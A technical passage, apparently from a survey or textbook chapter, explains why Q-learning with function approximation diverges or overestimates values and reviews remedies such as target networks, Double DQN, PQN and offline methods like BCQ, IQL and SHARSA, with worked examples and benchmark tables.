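Combining Q-learning with a network removes the guarantee of convergence. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the danger with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, where w is a single adjustable weight. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 would be exactly right. The program trains only on the step from the first state to the second. The target for the first state is γ · 2w and its current estimate is w, so the update is

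w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 10, as in lecture slides by Hanna, the first target is 19.8 and w rises to 10.98. This also raises the second state's estimate from 20 to 21.96, so the next target is 21.74 and the TD error grows from 9.8 to 10.76. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

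This failure comes from combining function approximation (states share parameters), bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". In this example, removing any one of them stops the growth. With a separate table entry for each state, the first estimate would move to 0.99 times the second and stay there. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return of 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9.

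To see the effect of the data, suppose the second state leads to the end of the game. An agent that trained on its own play would take that last step as often as the first. The target for the last step is 0 and the estimate is 2w. Changing w by 1 changes this estimate by 2, which doubles the update, so w becomes w + 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = 0.6w. Together, the two updates multiply w by 0.66, so the estimates shrink towards their true value of 0.

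Value estimates can diverge even when the program has enough weights. In the usual form of Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, seven states share eight weights, which can represent the true values exactly, and every reward is 0. A program that updates all seven states equally often drives the weights towards infinity, because the policy it is learning about would spend almost all its time in one state. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* point out that instability is possible even when the policy is fixed, the estimates are linear in the weights and the program has a model.

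A target network slows the growth in the two-state example but doesn't stop it. While the target network holds an old weight w⁻, the target stays at 1.98w⁻ and w moves towards it. If the program refreshes the target network every 100 updates, w nearly reaches the target each time, so it grows 1.98-fold per 100 updates instead of 11,500-fold.

*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) shows that the target network stops the divergence in Baird's example. The example has enough weights to fit every target exactly, so each period between updates of the target network amounts to a sweep of value iteration, which shrinks the errors. When the weights cannot fit all the targets, the target network alone can fail to prevent divergence. The paper therefore combines it with truncation, which caps the estimates.

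### The search for divergence in Atari agents

DQN has all three ingredients, yet it learned to play many games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) looked for divergence in 336 versions of DQN. They trained each version three times on each of 57 games, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each. The versions differed in network size, how they computed the target, how many rewards they summed before bootstrapping, and how strongly they favoured stored steps with large TD errors.

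The estimates did not grow without limit in any run, but many exceeded 100, the largest possible value, which van Hasselt and colleagues called soft divergence. Estimates often rose above a million and then usually fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way if it has a second adjustable parameter u, with estimated values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). Its estimates first grow rapidly and then converge to 0.

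Soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning without a target network, and much less often in runs with one. Among the plain Q-learning runs, three other choices mattered:

- **Bootstrapping.** When the target contained one reward before the next value estimate, 94% of runs exceeded 100. With ten rewards, 21% did.
- **Off-policy data.** The share rose from 52% to 77% as the program favoured steps with large TD errors more strongly.
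- **Network size.** Larger networks exceeded 100 more often than small ones, 67% against 53%. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a network with more parameters might behave more like a table.

Runs with impossible values usually scored worse, but some plain Q-learning runs had values of around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Larger networks also played better, even though they were less stable. The best version used a large network and the plain Q-learning target, with ten rewards before bootstrapping.

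Unlimited divergence therefore seems to be rare in DQN-like agents, at least in runs a tenth of the usual length, though no theorem rules it out. Hanna suggests that off-policy learning may be safe when the policy that collects the data is close to the one the agent is learning about, since both then visit similar states.

### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Estimates that stay finite can still be too high on average. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many failures of Q-learning to the maximum in its target. If the estimates are too high for some actions and too low for others, the maximum tends to be an overestimate.

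Take n actions with the same true value, and give each estimate an independent random error, uniform between −ε and ε. On average, n random points divide this interval, which has length 2ε, into n + 1 equal gaps. The highest point therefore lies one gap below the top, at

ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum is too high, on average by a third of ε for two actions and by 0.89ε for the 18 actions of an Atari joystick. The Q-learning target multiplies this excess by the discount factor. The excess disappears if one action is better than all the others by more than 2ε, because the errors are then too small to change which action looks best.

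Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to earlier states, where taking the maximum again adds more. Suppose all 18 actions are equally good in every state and new errors of the same size keep appearing. The overestimate b then settles where b = γ(b + 0.89ε), so b is about 89ε when γ = 0.99. Errors of at most 0.1 in each estimate would produce an average overestimate of almost 9.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved that estimation errors from any source, not just random noise, can make the highest value estimate too high. If the errors for n equally good actions add up to 0 and their average square is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(n − 1)). They also fitted curves to the exact values of ten actions at a few states, which differed for each action. Even with exact data, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true values almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed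 through all the data points but overestimated more between those points. A neural network faces a similar problem because it has to estimate values for many screens it has never seen.

### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), proposed to learn two sets of action values, Q₁ and Q₂, from different experience. To update Q₁, the program uses Q₁ to choose the best-looking next action but takes that action's value from Q₂:

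target for Q₁ = r + γ Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′).

To update Q₁, Double Q-learning chooses the action with the highest estimate in Q₁ but takes that action's value from Q₂. To update Q₂, it swaps their roles. Suppose three actions all have a true value of 10, Q₁ estimates them at 9, 12 and 10, and Q₂ at 11, 9 and 10. Ordinary Q-learning with Q₁ would use the maximum, 12. Double Q-learning chooses the second action, which has the highest estimate in Q₁, and uses its Q₂ estimate of 9. This is too low, but if the errors in Q₂ are independent of those in Q₁ and average out to 0, the value will be right on average. When the actions differ in true value, the method tends to underestimate the value of the best one, because the action with the highest Q₁ estimate is sometimes a worse one.

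Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted the idea to DQN with almost no extra computation. In their Double DQN, the online network chooses the next action and DQN's existing target network estimates that action's value.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN's average value estimate for the states it visited during training with the discounted returns the trained agent actually received. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, and vastly so in some. Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to its actual returns. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell when its estimates began to shoot up, while Double DQN remained stable.

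| Score relative to a human tester, 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Usual start, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Start from human play, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Start from human play, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The second test started from positions a human expert had reached, so an agent couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. The tuned version updated its target network a third as often, among other changes.

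Results varied widely between games. In the first test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18. It scored 397% to DQN's 17% in Double Dunk and 617% to 233% in Road Runner, but 21% to DQN's 63% in Centipede. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used settings that other researchers had tuned for DQN, which may explain some of the losses.

They concluded that overestimation, not the deadly triad, had caused the instability in games like Asterix. The 2018 experiments suggest that both contribute. One version corrected for overestimation but took its values from the online network, so its targets were less steady than those a target network provides. Its estimates exceeded 100 in 33% of runs, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning and about 10% for double Q-learning with a target network.

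### When overestimation does no harm

An agent chooses by comparing actions, so overestimating all their values by the same amount doesn't change its choices. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver accepted this and gave the example of Pong, where DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating values. In most games, however, the errors differ across states and actions, and bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are better.

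Optimism can also help an agent explore. Many programs assign high values to actions the agent has little data on, so that it tries them, and lower these values as it learns more. Q-learning's overestimates are less useful because they appear after the program updates an estimate, even in states the agent has visited often. Thrun and Schwartz had already observed that such overestimates can prevent an agent from learning the best policy. An agent that keeps playing will at least try the actions it overrates and see the results, which an agent that learns only from recorded data cannot do.

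### Double Q-learning, ten years later

In Double DQN, the target network is an old copy of the online network, so it shares many of the same errors. Just after each target update, the two networks are identical and the method is ordinary Q-learning. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except Montezuma's Revenge.

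Their own method, Deep Double Q-learning, is closer to the original idea. It trains two value functions on different samples from the buffer, each with targets that use the other's values. The two functions share every layer of one network except the output layer. The method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and learned better in 47. Its overall score, an average over the middle half of the results, was 31% higher.

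Nagarajan and colleagues then made the two value functions more independent. With two completely separate networks, overestimation fell so far that the estimates were often too low, and the advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23%. When they also gave each network its own replay buffer, the bias fell further, but scores on 11 games dropped substantially. Sharing layers and data probably helps the networks learn useful features of the screen, which can outweigh the harm from somewhat inflated values.

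Deep Double Q-learning also trains half as often as Double DQN, but its bias remained smaller when Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of updates, so training frequency does not seem to explain the difference. The extra updates made its scores worse. Training Double DQN half as often did not improve its scores.

### How long to keep the target fixed

A program that rarely renews its target network trains on outdated values, while one that renews it often loses the stability. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analysed this choice for Q-learning with a table. Between two renewals, the program in effect tries to carry out one sweep of value iteration, using random samples instead of exact averages. If E is the largest value error before this approximate sweep and η is the expected error of the approximation, the expected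 error afterwards is at most

γE + η.

Early in training the error E is large, so even an inaccurate sweep reduces it. Later, the sweep's inaccuracy η becomes the limit. If η stays constant, the bound on the error stops falling at η/(1 − γ), or 100η for γ = 0.99. The program should therefore start with short intervals between renewals and lengthen them, so that it averages over more samples as the values improve. According to the theory, each interval should be about γ^(−2/3) times as long as the last. For γ = 0.99 this is an increase of 0.67% per renewal, which doubles the interval after about 100 renewals.

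In tests on a small grid world and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, training sometimes failed completely with very short fixed intervals. With medium intervals, the agent learned quickly but then stopped improving, and with long ones it learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the interval during training helped when it started short and did no harm when it started long. Weissmann and colleagues traced the failure of the shortest interval to large overestimates early in training, so a well-chosen interval also helps against overestimation.

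In *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) studied estimates that are linear in shared weights, as in the two-state example. If an exact fit to each set of frozen targets would shrink the errors from one renewal to the next, learning converges whenever the interval between renewals is long enough and the step size is small enough. An exact fit does not shrink the errors in the two-state example, because it multiplies w by 1.98 each time.

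Q-learning can also converge to incorrect values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that target networks change how the weights move during training but not the solution they converge to, which is a set of weights that best fits the targets computed from those same weights. The true values may be ones that no setting of the weights can represent.

Other researchers have tried to keep the targets both stable and recent. *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2025) replaces the periodic copies with a target network that continuously follows the online one, so there is no copying interval to choose. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) keeps the copies but gives more weight to stored steps on which the two networks largely agree. On a representative set of ten Atari games, this raised the median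 peak score by 38% and lengthened training by less than 4%.

### Training without a target network

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) dropped the target network and the large replay buffer. Their program, PQN, plays many copies of a game at once and trains on the newest steps from all of them. The copies are in different situations, so the data are varied without a buffer. A version with a million-step buffer reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train.

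For stability, PQN relies on layer normalisation, which rescales a hidden layer's outputs for each input so that their overall size stays within a fixed limit. In the two-state example, w grows because the second state's estimate is twice as sensitive to w as the first's. If both estimates equalled w, each update would multiply w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.99 − 1) = 0.999, so w would shrink.

Gallici and colleagues proved that Q-learning converges, even with off-policy data, if the normalised layer is wide enough and training includes a penalty on large weights. With both measures, the estimates also converged in Baird's counterexample, mostly because of the normalisation. In all their other experiments, normalisation alone was enough. The theorem guarantees convergence to values that fit their own targets, so here too the values can be wrong.

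PQN also adds up several rewards before it relies on a value estimate. On ten Atari games this worked much better than bootstrapping after a single step, in line with the 2018 experiments. Over all 57 games, PQN matched the median score of Rainbow, a program that combines several improvements to DQN. PQN trained about 50 times faster than Rainbow, which needs around three days per game, but it used somewhat more frames. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN and changes the layers that process the image.

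PQN reached human level in 40 of the 57 games. It fell short mainly in games where rewards are hard to find, and Gallici and colleagues attribute this to its simple exploration method of taking random actions.

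## Simulated robots learning from recorded data: untried actions and long tasks

An Atari agent that overrates an action will eventually try it and observe the result. Robots can't always practise this freely, because each attempt takes time and a bad one may break something. Offline learning instead uses a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a log of how a person or another program controlled the robot. Most research on it uses simulated robots, because researchers can run the finished policy in simulation and compare its actual return with the estimate.

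### Actions missing from the record

A robot's action is a list of motor forces. There are infinitely many such lists, so a program can't check the value of each one and take the highest. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common method for such problems, trains two networks. The critic estimates the action value Q(s, a). The policy network outputs one action π(s) for each state, and training adjusts it so that the critic's estimate of that action rises. The critic learns from the target

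r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

in which the policy's action takes the place of the maximum in Q-learning.

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the record, but the action π(s′) may not. If the record contains nothing like that action, the critic's estimate is a guess based on other actions, and no recorded outcome tests it. Training moves the policy towards actions the critic rates highly, so the policy tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated, and the target passes these overestimates on to earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* calls the harm from bootstrapping on such actions "bootstrapping error".

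A small example from Fujimoto and colleagues has two states and two actions. Action 1 in the first state gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The record contains only optimal behaviour, which is to take action 1 in the first state, moving to the second, and action 0 in the second state, moving back. With γ = 0.9, these two choices are worth 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. An older method that estimates values from similar recorded cases learns both numbers exactly. When the record lacks an action in one state, the method uses that action's value from another state. It therefore assigns action 1 a value of 5.26 in the second state too. This is more than the 4.74 for action 0, so the agent wrongly chooses action 1 there.

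This older method uses only recorded actions in its targets, so its values stay finite. A method like DQN would also use the borrowed value in the target. The estimate x for action 1 would then follow x ← 1 + 0.9x and settle at 10, almost twice the true value. If the network's estimate for the second state were 20% higher than the recorded value, the update would be x ← 1 + 1.08x, and x would grow without limit.

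An offline agent never tries action 1 in the second state, so it keeps the wrong value however long it trains.

The estimates also get worse when the world involves chance, because a few recorded outcomes may misrepresent the probabilities. Training makes the estimates worse too, because it fits the critic most closely to the actions that are common in the record, which may not be the ones the new policy takes.

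### Three records of a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with three kinds of record:

- **Final buffer.** A DDPG agent practised for a million steps with large random changes to its actions. The record contains everything it did.
- **Concurrent.** One agent practised for a million steps with small random changes. A second agent trained alongside it on the same growing record but had no influence on what went into it.
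- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent produced a million steps of expert behaviour.

They also ran each offline agent's policy to measure its actual return. In all three cases, the offline agent performed much worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

The concurrent case is the most surprising, because the offline agent did worse in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The acting agent's value estimates remained stable. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that differences between the two initial policies were enough to cause this. The acting agent tried the actions its own critic rated highest, so the resulting data soon corrected that critic's mistakes but not those of the offline agent's critic.

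Better data did not help. Trained on the expert record, the offline agent quickly learned to take actions the expert never took, because the critic overrated them. The final buffer's large and varied record did not prevent the problem either.

### Choosing among recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is batch-constrained Q-learning. Its simplest form keeps a table of values and, when computing the target, takes the maximum only over actions recorded in the next state. In the two-state example, action 0 is the only action recorded in the second state, so the target for the first state is 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26 and the agent acts optimally.

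They proved that this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded steps, if outcomes don't depend on chance and the record includes an action from every non-final state it reaches. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the recorded behaviour, and it can do better by joining the start of one recorded attempt to the end of another. The guarantee fails when outcomes depend on chance, because a single recorded step then doesn't show everything an action can lead to.

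With continuous actions, the record almost never contains exactly the same state twice. The version for neural networks, called BCQ, therefore looks for similar actions:

1. A network trained to imitate the record proposes n actions for the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ, to raise its estimated value.
3. The agent takes the proposal that the critic rates highest.

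BCQ trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate when it computes targets. This reduces the value of actions for which their estimates differ, which often have little data. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the method only imitates the recorded actions, and with very large n and Φ it becomes ordinary Q-learning.

BCQ was the only method in the comparison that matched or beat the recorded behaviour in every test. In one test, the record came from an expert that took a random action 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert, so it did more than copy. But when the record contained clean expert behaviour, plain imitation did best, and a larger Φ lowered BCQ's performance and made its values less stable.

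### What the remedies cost

Later methods mostly restrain the policy, the critic or the use of the maximum.

A simple way to keep the policy near the record is to subtract a penalty for distance. The policy then maximises

Q(s, a) − α × (distance from the recorded action)².

Suppose that the recorded action is 0 and that the critic's estimate rises by 2 for every unit of action, even for actions far outside the record. The policy maximises 2a − αa² and so chooses a = 1/α. With α = 10 it chooses 0.1, and with α = 0.1 it chooses 10. The right α depends on how far the critic can be trusted, which is hard to know offline. In a simulator, researchers can try several settings and keep the best. Doing the same with a real robot would require the practice that offline learning is meant to avoid.

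Conservative methods instead lower the critic's estimates for actions outside the record, so that the policy avoids them. This also lowers the estimates for good actions that are rare in the record. A related method trains several critics and avoids actions for which their estimates differ. Fujimoto and colleagues tried this with four and with ten critics on expert data. The values became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

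A program can also avoid evaluating untried actions. SARSA uses the recorded next action a′ in its target, r + γQ(s′, a′). It learns the values of the recorded behaviour, and the policy improves on that behaviour by choosing the actions with the highest values. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead estimates how well the best recorded actions do. It fits V(s) to the values of recorded actions but counts an error more heavily when V is too low than when it is too high, for example nine times as much. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the average is 5, but this fit gives 9, because 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.1 × 9. A rare good action has little effect, however. If only one recorded action in a hundred is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the same fit gives 0.83.

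All these methods tie the agent at least loosely to the recorded behaviour, and in 2019 they often did no better than that behaviour. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), when all the data came from a single policy, the existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy.

### A thousand times more data

A bigger record leaves fewer actions untested. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, examined how far this helps. They produced records of up to one billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size, for four tasks:

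- **Cubes.** A robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions.
- **Two puzzles.** A robot arm solves the game Lights Out on a board of 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing one button also switches its neighbours.
- **Maze.** A humanoid robot walks to a given place in a large maze, which can take thousands of steps.

Scripted controllers generated the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. They had no access to the goals that the agents would later have to reach.

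Park and colleagues deliberately kept the rest of the problem easy. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out test goals that might require generalising beyond the data. They also checked that standard methods learned well from the same kind of data when there were only two cubes or 16 buttons.

They then trained four standard methods. The first imitated the recorded actions, and the second was IQL. The third, SAC+BC, combined a critic with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The fourth, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), learns which states tend to follow which actions and does not bootstrap. None solved all four tasks, and none ever succeeded with the eight cubes.

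On the 20-button puzzle, IQL's success rate, averaged over five goals, was 20% with ten million steps of data, 20% with 100 million and 19% with a billion. At all three sizes, IQL reached one goal almost every time and never reached the other four.

Larger networks were not enough either. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, which took eight days. Success rates improved somewhat on some tasks, then levelled off or fell. They also tried ten critics instead of two, a different network design, lower learning rates, larger batches and training for five times as long. Several of these changes helped in the maze, but none worked on all four tasks.

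### The combination lock

Park and colleagues suspected that the horizon was the problem, because errors in bootstrapped targets can add up from the goal back to the start. They tested this on a task whose recorded data covers everything, including every action.

The task is a combination lock with H states in a row. Each state has two actions. The correct one moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the first state. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state, and rewards are not discounted, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps that remain.

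Park and colleagues compared two versions of DQN, one with ordinary 1-step targets and one with targets that add up 64 recorded rewards before using a value estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the goal reaches the first state through a chain of about 4,100 1-step targets, or 64 of the longer ones. If every target added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the first state's value would be wrong by about 410 with 1-step targets and 6.4 with the longer ones.

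These errors are also largest where the smallest error can change the agent's choice. A wrong action loses 1,001 steps after 1,000 correct ones, but only one step in the first state. In that state, the agent compares moving to the second state with staying where it is. If it overestimates the first state's value by just over 1 more than it overestimates the second's, staying looks better and the agent never leaves.

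As the locks grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the success rate of 1-step DQN fell faster than that of 64-step DQN. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the value errors of 1-step DQN were much larger and grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues could not rule out that a much larger network with a very low learning rate would succeed, but training it would take a lot of computation.

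### Why a small TD error proves little

An error that two successive estimates share largely cancels out of the TD error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, worked out the consequences for the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. In a world without chance and with a fixed policy, it is the same as the TD error, apart from the sign. If Δ is the value error, then

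Bellman error = Δ(s, a) − γΔ(s′, a′),

averaged over the possible next states and actions.

With γ = 0.99, a critic whose estimates are all too high by 100 has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. A critic whose estimates are too high or too low by 1 at random is a hundred times more accurate, but the average size of its Bellman error is also about 1. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when the average Bellman error is 1, the average value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100. The combination lock has no discounting, so the value error of the first state is the sum of all the Bellman errors on the way to the goal, and thousands of small ones can add up to a large total.

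An incomplete record makes the problem worse. Suppose all rewards are 0 and the record contains only the step from one state to a second. A critic that values the first state at 99 and the second at 100 satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, because 0.99 × 100 = 99, even though both true values are 0. Any other pair in the same ratio also satisfies it, so training on this record can't determine which pair is correct.

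To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics to estimate the value of a fixed expert policy for simulated robots. One method minimised the Bellman error directly and could change the estimates on both sides of the equation. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, kept the target fixed during each update, as DQN does. The recorded data came from either the expert or noisy versions of it. The table gives the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

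| Robot and record | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fixed targets: Bellman error | Fixed targets: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, most noise | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, expert | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, most noise | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With the noisiest Humanoid record, the direct method had a Bellman error almost 7,000 times smaller but a value error six times larger. It had made the two sides of the Bellman equation agree by adjusting the values of actions outside the record. Fixed targets prevent this, but they work only if the network estimates the values of those actions reasonably well while it is still training. Park and colleagues also tried the direct method on their four tasks and got no useful result.

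The Bellman error can still help to train a critic, but not to choose between critics trained in different ways. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it rose and fell with the value error when the data came from the policy being evaluated and the training method stayed the same.

### Shorter chains and shorter plans

The 64-step targets in the combination lock are an example of n-step targets:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, π(sₙ)).

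The n-step targets make the chain of estimates n times shorter, but they assume that the recorded actions inside each segment were good. If the script makes an arm pick up the right cube and then drop it in the wrong place, the target lowers the value of picking it up. This problem did not arise with the combination lock because its 64-step record contained only runs of correct actions and runs of wrong ones, so a correct action never came before a mistake in the same segment.

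Long tasks also make the policy harder to learn, even if the values are perfect. The best next step towards the far end of a maze depends on the whole layout, while the best step towards a point a few metres ahead depends mostly on what is nearby. A hierarchical policy therefore has an upper level that chooses a subgoal, such as a place to be in 50 steps' time, and a lower level that chooses the actions that lead there. It works only if the lower level can reach the subgoals.

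Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of values and the policy's task:

1. An upper-level network trained by imitation proposes 32 subgoals that resemble states the record reaches 25 or 50 steps later.
2. An upper-level critic, trained by SARSA with n-step targets, picks the best of them.
3. A lower-level network, also trained by imitation, outputs an action towards that subgoal.

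Like BCQ, SHARSA chooses only among proposals that resemble the recorded data. Its lower level copies recorded behaviour, so the method relies on the assumption that short segments of the data are close to optimal. A variant, double SHARSA, relaxes this assumption by also using a critic at the lower level to choose among 32 candidate actions.

The table shows average success rates after training on a billion recorded steps, or 100 million for the maze. HIQL combines value learning like IQL's with a hierarchical policy.

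| Method | Cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| IQL | 0% | 19% | 12% | 17% |
| CRL | 0% | 19% | 12% | 76% |
| SAC+BC | 0% | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| SAC+BC with n-step targets | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
| Hierarchical imitation | 27% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| HIQL | 22% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | 16% | 98% | 72% | 68% |

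The best evidence that value errors accumulate is that n-step targets raised SAC+BC's success rate from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze, with networks of the same size. On the cubes, however, n-step targets did not help, and the best result came from hierarchical imitation, which has no value function. The main obstacle in that task was apparently the complexity of the policy.

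### Is the horizon really the cause?

No method mastered all four tasks, and none reached the fifth goal of the 24-button puzzle with any amount of data. More data sometimes lowered success rates. For example, SHARSA's success rate with the cubes fell from 36% at 100 million steps to 21% at a billion. In the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park conceded that techniques such as n-step targets and hierarchies reduce the problem only by a constant factor. With 50-step targets, a task of 4,000 steps still needs a chain of 80 estimates, and a task ten times as long needs 800.

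Theoretical results don't settle whether the problem can be solved. Park and colleagues cite work on online learning which suggests that a long horizon need not be a fundamental obstacle. But Fujimoto and colleagues, in a 2022 paper, cite several results for offline learning in which the number of recorded steps an agent needs grows exponentially with the horizon when the data come from a policy other than the one it is learning about.

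Poor coverage may also explain more of the failures than Park and colleagues allow. They checked their data on smaller versions of the tasks, but the number of situations grows quickly with the number of objects. Sixteen buttons have 65,536 on-off patterns, 20 have about a million and 24 have almost 17 million. By Park and colleagues' count, the largest records contain about ten million basic actions such as a button press, so they can't include every pattern of the 24-button puzzle, although a network may generalise to the missing ones. SHARSA's drop from 96% to 71% between the two puzzles could come from thinner coverage as well as from a longer task.

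Most real datasets are much smaller and less varied than these, so untried actions may well be a bigger problem for them than the horizon. Park and colleagues did not claim otherwise, since they deliberately removed the coverage problem to see what other problems would remain.

### Replies from 2026

Several newer methods try to keep the benefit of n-step targets without trusting every recorded action. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) uses the fact that acting optimally from the start is on average at least as good as following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. The recorded segment therefore gives a lower bound on the value, not a target.

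Suppose that eight recorded steps each give a reward of −1 and lead to a state with an estimated value of −20, without discounting. The value of the first action must therefore be at least −28. Training raises a critic's estimate of −35 but leaves an estimate of −22 unchanged, because the recorded actions may have been poor. An ordinary 8-step target would pull the estimate of −22 down toward −28.

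The same rule also sets an upper limit on later values. If the best estimated value at the start of the segment is −30, a state eight steps later can't be worth more than −22. If the critic estimates its value at −10, training lowers the estimate. The method adds penalties for violations in both directions to ordinary 1-step learning, and these make each update about 5% slower.

Abraham and colleagues tested it in the same giant maze, and let the agent practise after learning from the recorded data. With 64-step segments, the average success rate over five goals was 75.7%, compared with 0% for 1-step learning, 38.4% for 4-step targets and 6.1% for 64-step targets. In 14 of 15 runs with 1-step learning, the average value estimate rose above 0, sometimes beyond 900, although no reward in this task is positive. With the new penalties, the estimates stayed within the possible range.

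These results differ sharply from those of Park and colleagues, whose 50-step targets reached 91% in this maze. The two experiments used different data, policies and training procedures, so the figures are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that long n-step targets work well only under favourable conditions.

The lower bound holds on average, but the program applies it to single recorded segments, so a lucky segment can push a value too high when outcomes are partly random. Abraham and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the robots' actions, and their method did at least as well as 1-step learning at every noise level.

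*Limiting-Kernel Q(λ)* (Ok, Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues, 2026) shows how sensitive long targets can be to a change of policy. For one family of n-step methods with γ = 0.99, 64 steps and full weight on every step, it guarantees convergence only if the recorded policy and the new one agree on about 99.5% of their action probabilities in every state. Learning may still succeed when the policies agree less than this. The paper also introduces a method that uses a long-run average of the TD errors to estimate the part of the future that an n-step calculation leaves out. This method improved on n-step methods in most of the paper's tests on simulated robots, especially in long tasks.

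In Q-chunking, which Li, Zhou and Levine introduced in 2025, the critic gives a value to a chunk of several consecutive actions instead of a single action. A poor third action then lowers the value of that chunk, but a better chunk with the same first action can still score well.

This works only if the chunk would have the same result when the robot carries it out without looking. Suppose that a person in the record tightened the grip because a cube was slipping. The critic sees that the sequence "reach, tighten, lift" went well, but a robot that commits to it in advance will tighten its grip whether or not the cube slips. Li, Park and Levine, in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, measured the mismatch by ε, the largest difference in probability between where a chunk leads in the record and where it leads when the robot carries it out blindly. For chunks of h actions, the loss in value is at most on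 the order of

ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γʰ)).

With γ = 0.99, chunks of five actions and ε = 0.001, this is about 2, up to a constant factor. By comparison, the maximum return is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues also proved that in some problems a robot that completes every chunk loses a large part of the possible return, while one that carries out only the first action and then chooses again loses little. Their method therefore trains the critic on long chunks but has the policy choose only short ones. A second critic, trained with the same kind of lopsided fit that IQL uses, estimates the value of a short chunk followed by the best recorded continuation. The robot can react sooner to a slipping cube, and value information still travels back from the goal in long steps.

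## MuZero and TD-MPC2: planning with a learned model

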